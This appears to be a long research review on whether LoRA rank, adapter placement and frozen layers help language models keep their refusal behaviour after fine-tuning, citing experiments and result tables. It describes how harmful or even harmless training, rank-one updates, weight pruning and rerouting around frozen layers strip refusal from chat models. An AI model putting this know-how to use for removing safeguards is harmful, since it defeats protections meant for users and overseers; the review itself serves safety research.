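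Developers who use default settings can still reasonably prefer LoRA or IA3 to a trained prompt, as Taraghi and colleagues advise. It is not known whether trained prompts would still be less safe with better starting values and a learning rate chosen for them.

### Variants of LoRA and partial training

Changing the form of the low-rank update does not reliably protect safety either. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that the LoRA variants DoRA and PiSSA also weaken safety when the fine-tuning data are harmless.

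Another group of methods trains a small subset of the model's existing parameters without adding new ones. The closest evidence on these methods comes from image generators. *SPQR* (2025) found that LoRA often preserved safety at least as well as training only the cross-attention weights, which connect the image to the text prompt.

The best-known selective method for language models trains only the bias terms, constants that a layer adds after multiplying its input by a weight matrix. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) showed that this could match full fine-tuning on BERT, a small older model, when there was little or moderate training data. The method changes only about 0.05% of the parameters, which might help preserve safety. However, it performs much worse than other methods on models with more than a billion parameters, according to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up*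 (2023). It also can't be applied to the original LLaMA models as they stand, because they have no bias terms.

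## Does a lower adapter rank protect safety?

It is uncertain whether a lower rank protects safety, because the two direct tests found differences in opposite directions. Image generators were less safe after fine-tuning at rank 16 than at rank 4, while chat models were slightly safer on average at rank 16, though not significantly. Neither study showed that its adapters were trained to the same extent at every rank.

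### What a low rank can and cannot prevent

The argument for protection is that a lower rank limits how many directions an adapter can change in each matrix. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-4 adapter leaves at least 4092 independent output directions untouched, while full fine-tuning can change all 4096. If refusal depends on many directions, a low-rank update should miss most of them. *SPQR*, the study of image generators, offers a similar explanation, that LoRA's updates rarely disturb what keeps the model safe because they are small and affect few directions.

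The objection is that refusal may itself depend on only a few directions, in which case one badly placed change is enough. A toy matrix with three inputs and three outputs shows how. Suppose its outputs carry signals for grammar, arithmetic and refusal:

```
    [ 2  0  1 ]   grammar
W = [ 1  3  0 ]   arithmetic
    [ 0  1  2 ]   refusal
```

The input (1, 1, 1) gives outputs of 3, 4 and 3. Now let B be the column (0, 0, 1) and A the row (0, −1, −2). Their product has rank one, and adding it to W turns the bottom row into zeros:

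```
         [ 2  0  1 ]
W + BA = [ 1  3  0 ]
         [ 0  0  0 ]
```

The same input now gives 3, 4 and 0. The refusal signal is gone for every input, while grammar and arithmetic work exactly as before.

Other rank-one changes don't affect refusal. For example, adding 1 to the top-left number changes the outputs to 4, 4 and 3. Rank doesn't measure the size of a change either. Subtracting 0.01 from each number on the diagonal is a rank-three change, the highest possible here, but the outputs barely change, to 2.99, 3.99 and 2.99. Training determines which directions change and by how much.

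There is good evidence that refusal in real models depends on few directions. Arditi and colleagues claimed this in the title of a 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. According to *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Wei and colleagues also found in 2024 that the weights most critical for safety tend to lie in a low-rank part of the model.

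Later studies have found more directions that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of them, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to refusals of unclear or impossible requests. However, pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

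Even these larger numbers are small compared with the ranks people use. A rank-16 adapter can change five directions and still learn something else. The rank limit also applies to each matrix separately, so a model with 32 layers and adapters on four matrices per layer has 128 places where even a rank-one update can interfere with refusal.

### What harmless data push the model to do

A low-rank adapter can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, but whether harmless training has this effect depends partly on the data. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, rank-16 adapters greatly weakened Llama's refusal when trained on Alpaca but hardly affected it when trained on school mathematics.

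*SaLoRA* gives a mathematical reason why harmless data can affect safety at all. Let Wₛ be the part of a weight matrix that responds most strongly to harmful prompts, X the features of the harmless training examples as they enter the matrix, and Y its output. If the harmless examples also activate Wₛ, so that ‖WₛX‖ is greater than some number γ, then

‖Wₛ gradᵀ‖ > γ σmin(∂L/∂Y)

Here grad is the gradient for the change in the matrix, L is the training loss, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and σmin is the smallest singular value. If the right-hand side is above zero, the gradient overlaps with the safety-related weights, so training will disturb them. The expression does not include the rank.

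The smallest singular value can be close to zero, in which case the result guarantees only a tiny overlap. Overlap also doesn't show whether the disturbance weakens or strengthens refusal.

*SaLoRA* also describes training a simple classifier on each layer of the original Llama-2-7b-Chat to recognise harmful prompts with safe responses. When the researchers applied the same classifiers to models fine-tuned with LoRA at several ranks, accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. LoRA had therefore changed the features that the classifiers relied on, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show how often the models still refused.

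#### Spare rank in a simple model

The theory in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* gives a clearer prediction about rank. It concerns a linear model that has learned a base task and then trains on a new one that depends on different input directions. Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly and forgets the base task. If LoRA has at least the rank that the new task needs, its loss on the base task is at most about

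C × (r − r_new) / D

where C is the scale of the loss when the model has forgotten the base task, r_new is the rank the new task needs, and D is the intrinsic dimension of the base task. D is the sum of the squared singular values of the base task's weight matrix divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if a single direction does all the work and higher if many directions share it.

The formula reflects how LoRA uses its rank, first to learn the new task and then, if any is left, to erase the old task's strongest directions. Erasing them lowers the training loss slightly, because the old weights add a little noise to the output on the new data.

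The researchers use this result to explain why LoRA preserves reasoning, which they assume has a high intrinsic dimension. But the base task could equally be refusal. One unit of spare rank would erase refusal completely if it depended on a single direction, whereas each unit would erase a fifth of it if it depended equally on five. In the researchers' simulations, too, no rank kept the loss low on both tasks when the base task had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, but a wide range of ranks did when it was 118.5.

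This is the best theoretical case for a low rank, but it applies only if the rank is no higher than the new task needs. Nobody knows what that rank is for a dataset such as Alpaca. The theory also assumes that training continues until the loss can fall no further, but developers usually stop much sooner.

### Why a rank test must also report alpha

LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, so changing the rank can also change how strongly the adapter affects the model. If a researcher raises r from 4 to 16 and leaves α at 16, the scaling factor falls from 4 to 1. Any difference in safety could then come from the higher rank or the weaker scaling.

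In plain gradient descent, the size of the first step grows with (α/r)² × r, as calculated earlier, so a higher rank starts with larger steps even when the scaling factor α/r stays constant. The table compares three common ways of setting the scaling factor, with the first step at rank 8 set to 1.

| Rule | Scaling factor at ranks 4, 8 and 16 | Relative size of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| α fixed at 16 | 4; 2; 1 | 2; 1; 0.5 |
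| α set to 2r | 2; 2; 2 | 0.5; 1; 2 |
| Scaling factor proportional to 1/√r | 2.83; 2; 1.41 | 1; 1; 1 |

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) used the last rule because the standard one shrinks the update too much at high ranks, which slows learning. Under plain gradient descent, this rule keeps the size of the first step equal across ranks, but the first step is only a small part of a run. A good test of rank would therefore report both r and α and use a learning rate chosen for each rank.

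### Image generators lost more safety at higher ranks

The clearest evidence that a lower rank protects safety comes from *SPQR*. The researchers took versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion already trained not to produce images of nudity, violence and similar content. They fine-tuned these models on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs and tested them with harmful prompts. Two classifiers judged the images.

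The robustness score is 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. A higher score means the model kept its safety better. The researchers tested three ranks with four safety methods (AdvUnlearn, ESD, SPM and UCE).

| Safety method | Stable Diffusion version | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5 | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.1 | 0.201 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
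| AdvUnlearn | XL | 0.218 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| ESD | 1.5 | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| ESD | 2.1 | 0.985 | 0.957 | 0.879 |
| ESD | XL | 0.988 | 0.963 | 0.891 |
| SPM | 1.5 | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 |
| SPM | 2.1 | 0.758 | 0.589 | 0.412 |
| SPM | XL | 0.771 | 0.602 | 0.429 |
| UCE | 1.5 | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 |
| UCE | 2.1 | 0.931 | 0.834 | 0.689 |
| UCE | XL | 0.946 | 0.851 | 0.708 |

Robustness fell in all 12 rows each time the rank doubled. A pattern this regular is unlikely to be chance, even though only one random seed is listed.

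The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Under the formula, a score of 0.5 means no change, so most of these models would have become safer after fine-tuning. The formula also can't produce some of the published scores. A fifth safety method, SalUn, scored 1.000 after LoRA training, which would require its harmfulness to fall by more than seven points on a scale of 0 to 100. But the paper's safety score for SalUn before fine-tuning puts its harmfulness at only 0.2 on that scale. The order of the scores is therefore more reliable than the differences between them.

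The cause is also uncertain because the paper doesn't give α for any rank except the default, which was rank 8 with α = 16. If the researchers kept α at 16, the higher ranks had weaker scaling and still lost more safety, which would strengthen the case for a low rank. If they set α to 2r, the higher ranks may have lost more safety simply because they trained harder. In another of the paper's tests, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ steadily lowered robustness, so harder training alone can have this effect. The researchers did not report how well each rank's adapters learned the photographs.

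*SPQR* also compared LoRA at rank 8 with full fine-tuning and with training only the cross-attention weights, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 11 safety methods. LoRA kept safety better than full fine-tuning with six of the methods, worse with four, and equally well with one. Cross-attention training did better than full fine-tuning with only four. Training fewer parameters therefore did not guarantee safety, even though full fine-tuning ran longest, at 10 to 20 epochs, compared with 3 to 8 for cross-attention and 1 to 3 for LoRA.

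The LoRA rank could change whether full fine-tuning or LoRA looked safer. With AdvUnlearn, full fine-tuning scored 0.159, better than LoRA at rank 8 (0.087) but worse than LoRA at rank 4 (0.194). The same reversal occurred with SPM.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to chat models. The safety methods for image generators suppress particular content instead of teaching the model to refuse requests in words, and they may leave that content easier or harder to recover than refusal training does.

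### Language models show no clear effect of rank

Taraghi and colleagues ran a similar test on their four chat models. They trained LoRA adapters at ranks 4, 8 and 16 for five epochs on UltraFeedback, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and three runs per model. They scored safety as in their main experiment.

| Rank | α | Scaling factor | Average change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | +4.9 points |
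| 8 | 16 | 2 | +6.1 points |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | +7.1 points |

Safety improved at every rank, and slightly more at higher ranks. The difference between ranks 4 and 16 was about seven answers out of 330, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that rank doesn't matter, because the test compared averages for just four models and could have reached significance only if the ranks fell in nearly the same order in all four.

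A second judge, GPT-4.1, assessed two of the ranks and labelled 15.8% of the answers unsafe at rank 4 and 14.1% at rank 8. Llama Guard 2 also labelled more answers unsafe at rank 4 (13.8%) than at rank 8 (12.6%). The small difference between the ranks is therefore probably not specific to one judge.

The average gain may still come from the scaling factor, which fell to a quarter of its value as the rank rose, so the higher-rank adapters may have changed the models less. The gain may also come mostly from Mistral, the least safe of the four models before fine-tuning. In that case, it is weak evidence that LoRA preserves refusal at any rank.

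The same researchers also varied the number of trained vectors in the prompt-based methods. More vectors made P-tuning safer but prompt tuning less safe. With prompt tuning, the safety score dropped by an average of 6.3 points with 20 vectors and 13.2 points with 100. The number of trained parameters alone therefore doesn't determine the effect on safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used ranks 16 and 64 but averaged their safety results over both.

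#### A higher rank did not mean a much larger change

One study isolated rank more carefully but did not measure safety. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 Alpaca examples, with the scaling factor α set to twice the rank. The model was the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which has no chat or refusal training for fine-tuning to weaken, and the study included no harmful requests.

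Its measurements still help judge the claim that low-rank updates are small. Prasanth K compared the model's internal activations with and without each adapter. The rank-4 adapter has an eighth of the parameters of the rank-32 adapter but changed the activations almost as much. In layer 38 of 42, the average size of the difference was 321 at rank 4 and 331 at rank 32, an increase of 3%. In layer 22 it grew by 16%. The differences were also spread over all the dimensions of the activations, because each layer processes what the adapters in earlier layers have changed.

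These results come from one seed per rank. The adapters' training loss fell by about half, but the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts. So a measurable change in activations may have no visible effect on behaviour.

#### Forgetting depended on how much the model learned

Kalajdzievski's experiments suggest that a low rank reduces forgetting mainly by reducing learning. He trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on either OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers from OpenAI models, or 100 recent news articles. He attached adapters to all linear layers and varied their rank from 8 to 256, so the largest had 32 times as many parameters as the smallest.

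He measured forgetting by how much the fine-tuned model's predictions on encyclopedia text differed from the original model's. Ordinary test scores can hide this kind of change. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model chose the same answer as before on just 67.2% of the questions.

Forgetting increased with both the number of trained parameters and the number of training steps. But at the same training loss, a low-rank adapter had forgotten about as much as a high-rank one. A straight line relating loss to forgetting explained 94.5% of the variation on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles.

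If refusal followed the same rule, a lower rank would preserve safety only by making the model learn less of the new task. This is a guess, because the line describes predictions on encyclopedia text. Kalajdzievski also gives an example of a LoRA model that lost safe behaviour after training on the news articles, but one example can't show how the loss depends on rank. He did not include full fine-tuning in these comparisons, so they do not contradict the finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA sometimes forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn the new task equally well.

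### Adapters of rank one can install refusal

Low-rank adapters can also add refusal to a model that lacks it, so changing a small number of directions can greatly affect how a model handles harmful requests. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* tested three DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which solve mathematics and programming problems well but often comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning for five epochs or rank-one adapters on the MLP blocks for ten.

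Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the models about equally safe, but full fine-tuning noticeably reduced their reasoning ability, while LoRA left it close to the original level. In tests of several LoRA ranks on the 14B model, rank one gave the best balance between safety and mathematical reasoning, and nearly the best between safety and scientific reasoning.

The researchers then looked for the smallest set of adapters that still worked. Adding adapters to the attention blocks brought no clear benefit. Each MLP block in this model has three matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. Adapters on the up projections alone did at least as well as adapters on all three, while adapters on the down projections alone did noticeably worse. One rank-one adapter in each of 16 layers from the middle of the 48-layer model was often enough to make it refuse.

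Full fine-tuning on the same data changed far more directions. Stable rank, which has the same formula as the intrinsic dimension above, roughly counts the directions that account for most of a change. For the full fine-tuning updates, it was between 40 and 100 in most layers. Rank one was enough for the refusal data, so a high-rank update does not prove that the task needed a high rank.

LoRA did not preserve every kind of ability this well. When the researchers added refusal to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training, LoRA did not offer a good balance between safety and instruction following. Their explanation is that instruction following has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning. The model was also much smaller than the others, which could be part of the reason.

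Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had more success with ordinary chat models in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. The table shows how often jailbreaks from a separate collection, WildJailbreak, succeeded, and how the models scored on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks: before; full; LoRA | Conversation score: before; full; LoRA |
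|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05%; 0.05%; 7.80% | 7.65; 6.64; 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30%; 0.05%; 0.45% | 7.43; 6.06; 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70%; 0.00%; 7.15% | 6.55; 3.08; 6.20 |

Full fine-tuning stopped almost every jailbreak, but the models became worse at conversation and often refused harmless requests. LoRA stopped most jailbreaks with much smaller side effects. Mou and colleagues found that the adapter rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks weakened the safety gain somewhat, and very low ranks reduced general ability a little more.

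LoRA's updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, so smaller weight changes don't explain how it preserved general ability. Mou and colleagues think the direction of the updates does. They measured how much the safety updates overlapped with the main input directions of the original weight matrices, and LoRA typically scored below 0.1 while full fine-tuning generally scored above 0.4.

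However, training LoRA adapters on harmless finance or programming examples produced higher overlap, and the models lost more general ability. A low rank therefore doesn't always prevent an update from interfering with what the model already does. The training data also matter, and here harmless examples caused more interference than refusals did.

#### What this implies for removing refusal

If an update BA teaches a model to refuse, the update −BA reverses it exactly and has the same rank. So if 16 rank-one updates can make a model refuse, 16 rank-one updates can also undo that change, and no limit on the rank, however strict, can prevent this.

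This is certain only for refusal that an adapter installed. Ordinary chat models learn refusal through longer training that can change many more directions, and removing it may take an adapter of rank higher than one. But results from training on harmful data suggest that very small updates can damage these models too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which a rank-one adapter was enough to cause broad misbehaviour.

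Training on harmless data doesn't directly reward such an update. The researchers who installed refusal used examples that explicitly called for it, whereas Alpaca contains no examples that reward answering harmful requests. A low rank may therefore still reduce accidental damage, as it seems to have done in the image generators, but it can't prevent that damage.

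## Does it matter which layers and modules are trained?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by fine-tuning on harmless data, varying only which modules are trained, and measuring refusal. The indirect evidence is mixed. In one study of ordinary instruction data, freezing a few middle layers largely preserved refusal, but in another study, freezing the individual weights most important for safety barely helped. Models fine-tuned on harmful data can stop refusing harmful requests even when more than half of their layers are frozen.

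### Where adapters can go

Each layer of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B has seven large weight matrices. Four belong to the attention block. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens each token takes information from, and the value matrix determines what that information is. The output matrix converts the result into a vector that the layer adds to its running total for that token. The other three matrices belong to the MLP block. The gate and up projections each expand the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, and the down projection reduces the combined result back to 4,096.

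Researchers usually attach LoRA adapters to the query and value matrices, to all four attention matrices, or to all seven weight matrices in each layer ("all linear layers"). Adapting more matrices also means training more parameters. The table gives the totals for Llama-3.1-8B, whose key and value matrices are smaller than the other two attention matrices. The last column shows the rank each choice would need to match the parameter count of rank-16 adapters on all seven matrices.

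| Target modules | Trained parameters at rank 16 | Rank needed for 41.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 6.8 million | about 98 |
| All attention matrices | 13.6 million | about 49 |
| All linear layers | 41.9 million | 16 |

At equal rank, the widest choice of layers and modules trains six times as many parameters as the narrowest. Raising the rank of the narrower adapters can equalise the totals, but no comparison can hold both rank and parameter count constant, so a careful study would run one comparison at equal rank and another at equal parameter count. It would also have to measure how much each adapter learns. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters can learn less even at equal size. Such adapters may look safer for that reason alone.

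Safety researchers have not agreed on a standard set of layers and modules to train. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the experiments behind Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, two well-known methods for preserving safety, differed in which layers they adapted, as well as in rank, learning rate and number of epochs.

### Can developers leave the safety-relevant parts alone?

If refusal depended on a small, identifiable part of the model, a developer could freeze that part and train the rest. LoRA would make this easy, because a matrix without an adapter keeps its original weights.

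Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared how the vectors entering each layer differ between harmful and ordinary questions. They reported that a short run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model, which they called safety layers, does most to distinguish the two. To find where these layers begin and end, they scaled the weights of candidate layers up or down and measured how often the model wrongly refused harmless questions. Counting from zero, the safety layers were 6 to 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-Chat, 11 to 15 of 32 in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and 6 to 11 of 18 in Google's Gemma-2B.

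They then fine-tuned the models with these layers frozen and all others trainable, on ordinary instruction data and on data containing a hidden trigger. Freezing the layers largely preserved refusal, which full fine-tuning destroyed. This is the best evidence that the choice of layers matters when the data are harmless. But freezing any layers reduces how much of the model can change, so the result supports this particular choice only if freezing the same number of other layers protects refusal less.

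#### Freezing individual weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for single weights instead of layers. For each weight w they computed

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the model's loss on a given answer. This estimates how much the loss would change if w became zero. They calculated the score once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then picked out the weights that scored high on the first and not on the second.

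Deleting less than 3% of the weights in this way made Llama-2-7b-Chat answer nearly every harmful request, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that ordinary tasks also need, lowered accuracy to about 35%.

Weights that matter for safety but mostly not for other tasks seem ideal to freeze. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, up to two thirds of the model, while fine-tuning it on small numbers of examples from Alpaca. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the model then answered without a stock refusal phrase.

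| Share of weights frozen | 10 Alpaca examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing the weights that mattered most for safety helped noticeably only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples. With 100 examples, the model almost completely stopped refusing harmful requests, even though training could change only the third of its weights that mattered least for safety. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

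However, their training must have been unusually harsh. A hundred ordinary examples raised the rate to 94%, whereas Qi and colleagues, who also used AdvBench requests and a keyword judge, got 5.2% after fully fine-tuning the same model on all of filtered Alpaca. Freezing might protect more under gentler settings. But part of the improvement with ten examples may come from training fewer weights.

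The models, the settings and the parts that were frozen all differed, and any of these could explain why freezing worked for Li and colleagues and not here. When a single weight is frozen inside a trainable matrix, the matrix's output still changes as the other weights are trained. A frozen layer keeps computing the same function, although training can change the inputs it receives from earlier layers. Freezing a whole layer therefore preserves more of the original computation, but the model's behaviour can still change with either kind of freezing.

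### Frozen layers and harmful data

The most thorough tests of frozen layers use harmful training data, so they don't directly show what happens with benign fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether the layers where refusal can be repaired are also the layers to protect. They trained six aligned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

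To find which layers held the damage, researchers ran the original model and the damaged one on identical text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's internal vectors with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was at most 5% when they did this at layer 12, but 77–91% at layer 15, close to the original model's 92–96%. Most of the damage to refusal therefore seemed to lie in the first half of the model.

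They then repeated the training from the original model with layers 0 to 17 frozen. With 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell to 0–1%. The other five models, each with its own frozen layers, also stopped refusing almost completely. When the researchers repeated the patching on the new Llama models, refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28. The damage had moved to layers that the first run had not needed to change to remove refusal.

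As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama's layers, the total update shrank to 55% of its unrestricted size, but the average change in each matrix still being trained grew to 157%. These larger changes are one reason why the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to safety.

Lee and colleagues also tried freezing the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published, while fully fine-tuning the remaining layers of the same four models. Refusal fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave results they could not distinguish from these. Training only the bottom four layers reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models. Training only the top four reduced it to 16% or less in five of them, but the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 still refused 57–69% of requests.

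Freezing did make the answers less harmful. Llama Guard flagged fewer of them as unsafe in all six models, and in OLMo-2-13B the unsafe share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. The models often wrote a sentence calling the request illegal or unethical without using any of the phrases that the refusal classifier detects, so measuring only refusal would have missed this partial protection.

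#### When only a few examples are harmful

Freezing layers worked much better when the data contained few harmful examples. With all layers trainable, five harmful examples reduced Llama's refusal rate to 0–5%. The model still refused 91–96% of requests when the first 18 layers (0 to 17) were frozen, but only 16–24% when the last 18 were frozen. Both settings froze the same number of layers, so the difference depended on which ones. Freezing the first 18 still protected the model at ten harmful examples, but no longer did at 25.

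Lee and colleagues also mixed the harmful examples with ordinary ones from Alpaca. With 5% harmful examples, the frozen model refused 74–92% of requests and still learned the ordinary task. With 15%, it refused only 8–14%.

The mixed-data tests are the closest to benign fine-tuning among Lee and colleagues' frozen-layer tests, and they make Li and colleagues' positive result more believable. Training on harmful examples directly reinforces answering harmful requests. If freezing layers blocks the easiest way to learn those answers, further training favours any other change that makes them more likely. Ordinary examples don't directly reinforce harmful answers, so training on them may not cause such changes outside the frozen layers. However, Wei and colleagues' test gives reason for caution about this argument, because their model lost its refusals after training on harmless data.

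### Attention blocks, MLP blocks and refusal

Target modules are chosen by type of matrix rather than by depth. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares what attention and MLP blocks contribute to refusal in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each pair consists of a base model and its aligned version. The researchers did no fine-tuning themselves.

A simple classifier using only one block's output distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones better with attention outputs than with MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. Base models already carried information about whether a prompt was harmful, and alignment training did not systematically improve it.

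For refusal, they converted a token's vector at any point in the model into scores z for possible next words, as the last layer does, and computed

log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words)

A block "writes" refusal if this number rises when the model adds the block's output. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average rise on harmless prompts from the average rise on harmful ones, to exclude blocks that raise the number on every prompt. In all 18 aligned models, the MLP blocks together wrote more refusal than the attention blocks. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 64% of the MLP blocks' positive contributions to refusal, compared with 23% in the base models.

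In six Qwen models that can reason before answering, this writing was concentrated just before the first word of the answer and stayed weak during the reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the median total at that point was 13.9 for the MLP blocks and −1.5 for the attention blocks.

The measure treats every intermediate vector as if it were the model's final one before output, so it can miss an early block that contributes to a refusal without yet making refusal words more likely. It is therefore better evidence of where those words become more likely than of all the blocks that refusal depends on.

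#### Why frozen MLPs can still stop refusing

If MLP blocks write refusal, attaching adapters only to the attention matrices might seem safe. But an MLP block works on whatever the attention block gives it. Let x be a token's vector as it enters a layer, a the attention block's output and m the function that the MLP block computes. Leaving out normalisation, the layer's result is

x + a + m(x + a)

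An adapter on the attention matrices changes a to a + δ, and the result becomes

x + a + δ + m(x + a + δ)

Both lines apply the same function m, but to different inputs. Suppose one part of the MLP block adds max(0, 2h − 3) to the refusal signal, where h is the strength of the harmfulness signal it receives. When h = 3, this part adds 3. If the adapter weakens h to 1.5, this part adds nothing, even though its weights haven't changed.

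Weng and colleagues found this dependence in real models. The final refusal score shifted when they altered attention outputs in earlier layers. Much of the shift disappeared when they also reset the later MLP outputs to their original values, far more than when they reset later attention outputs instead. Changes in attention therefore affect refusal largely through MLP blocks whose weights are unchanged.

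LoRA can weaken refusal even when the MLP blocks are not trained. Cao and colleagues trained LoRA models on harmless instructions with adapters only on the attention matrices, and the models still lost many of their refusals. Lee and colleagues' LoRA runs on harmful data also adapted only attention matrices by default, and they removed nearly all refusal. Neither study shows whether adapting the MLP blocks as well would have been worse on harmless data.

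The opposite choice, adapting only the MLP blocks, might disturb safety less when training on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues found that the weights most important for safety and those most important for ordinary tasks overlapped less in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks. But harmless training can also change weights that weren't already important for ordinary tasks, and Weng and colleagues saw most of the refusal writing in late MLP blocks.

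Choosing layers by depth is no simpler, because studies locate safety at different depths. Li and colleagues place the layers most important for safety in the middle of the model, while Weng and colleagues find that the layers contributing most to refusal are near the end. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, trace safety to less than 1% of the parameters, in the first several layers. All three could be right, if a model detects harm in early layers and turns that into a refusal in later ones. But a developer who wanted to protect every step would then have few layers left to train.

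### The missing experiment

None of the experiments that vary the modules directly tests whether the choice affects how well safety is preserved. Vishnubhotla and colleagues averaged their safety results over both module choices, and Taraghi and colleagues report only social bias for different placements of IA3's vectors. The *SPQR* results on cross-attention concern image generators, and the up-projection result comes from installing refusal rather than preserving it.

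In *Towards Secure Tuning*, Du and colleagues (2024) analysed how robust each module is and set its learning rate accordingly. They report that this significantly reduced the rise in harmfulness after benign fine-tuning, with little effect on how useful the models were. The version published at ACL in July 2026, *Toward Secure Tuning*, develops the idea into a method that shifts more of the learning onto selected modules. These findings support the view that training some modules reduces safety more than training others. They don't show which of the three common choices is safest for a LoRA user, because the method changes how strongly each module trains instead of comparing those choices.

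The choice of modules could help explain why direct comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning disagree. Cao and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and found LoRA much safer, while Aliev and colleagues adapted all linear layers and found it less safe. The results of Luo and colleagues don't fit this pattern, because LoRA was safer despite much larger adapters, but their low learning rate may explain that. The Alpaca runs of Cao and colleagues could be repeated with adapters on all seven matrices, once at rank 16 and once at a rank low enough to match the original 13.6 million trainable parameters. This would show how much of LoRA's advantage in those runs came from keeping the MLP blocks frozen.

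## Do LoRA and full fine-tuning weaken refusal in the same way?

LoRA and full fine-tuning seem to weaken refusal in the same way, although they change a model's weights quite differently. Researchers examined two chat models and found that, after either kind of training, the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests survived at the end of the request but shrank just before the answer began. It shrank more after full fine-tuning. This evidence includes only 18 fully fine-tuned models, and it doesn't show that the shrinking causes the loss of refusal.

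### Does the model still recognise harmful requests?

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them and answer anyway. The compliance rate can be the same in both cases. LoRA could in principle cause one problem and full fine-tuning the other.

Cao and colleagues used linear probes to tell the two cases apart. When a model processes a token, each layer produces a vector called the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe turns this vector into a single score:

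score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. A probe this simple can't do much computation, so if it works, the hidden state must already encode the distinction in an easily readable form.

The researchers fitted a probe to every layer of each aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to 138 fine-tuned models, using 288 other requests of each kind. This tests whether the aligned model's own encoding of harmfulness remains after fine-tuning. A new probe fitted to each fine-tuned model might have found some other trace of harmfulness.

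They took readings at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed everything the user wrote. Chat software then adds a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The second position is the last of these tokens, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

Separation here is the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Measured at the end of the request, every fine-tuned model's separation was 0.97 to 1.13 times the aligned model's, including that of a Ministral-8B version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

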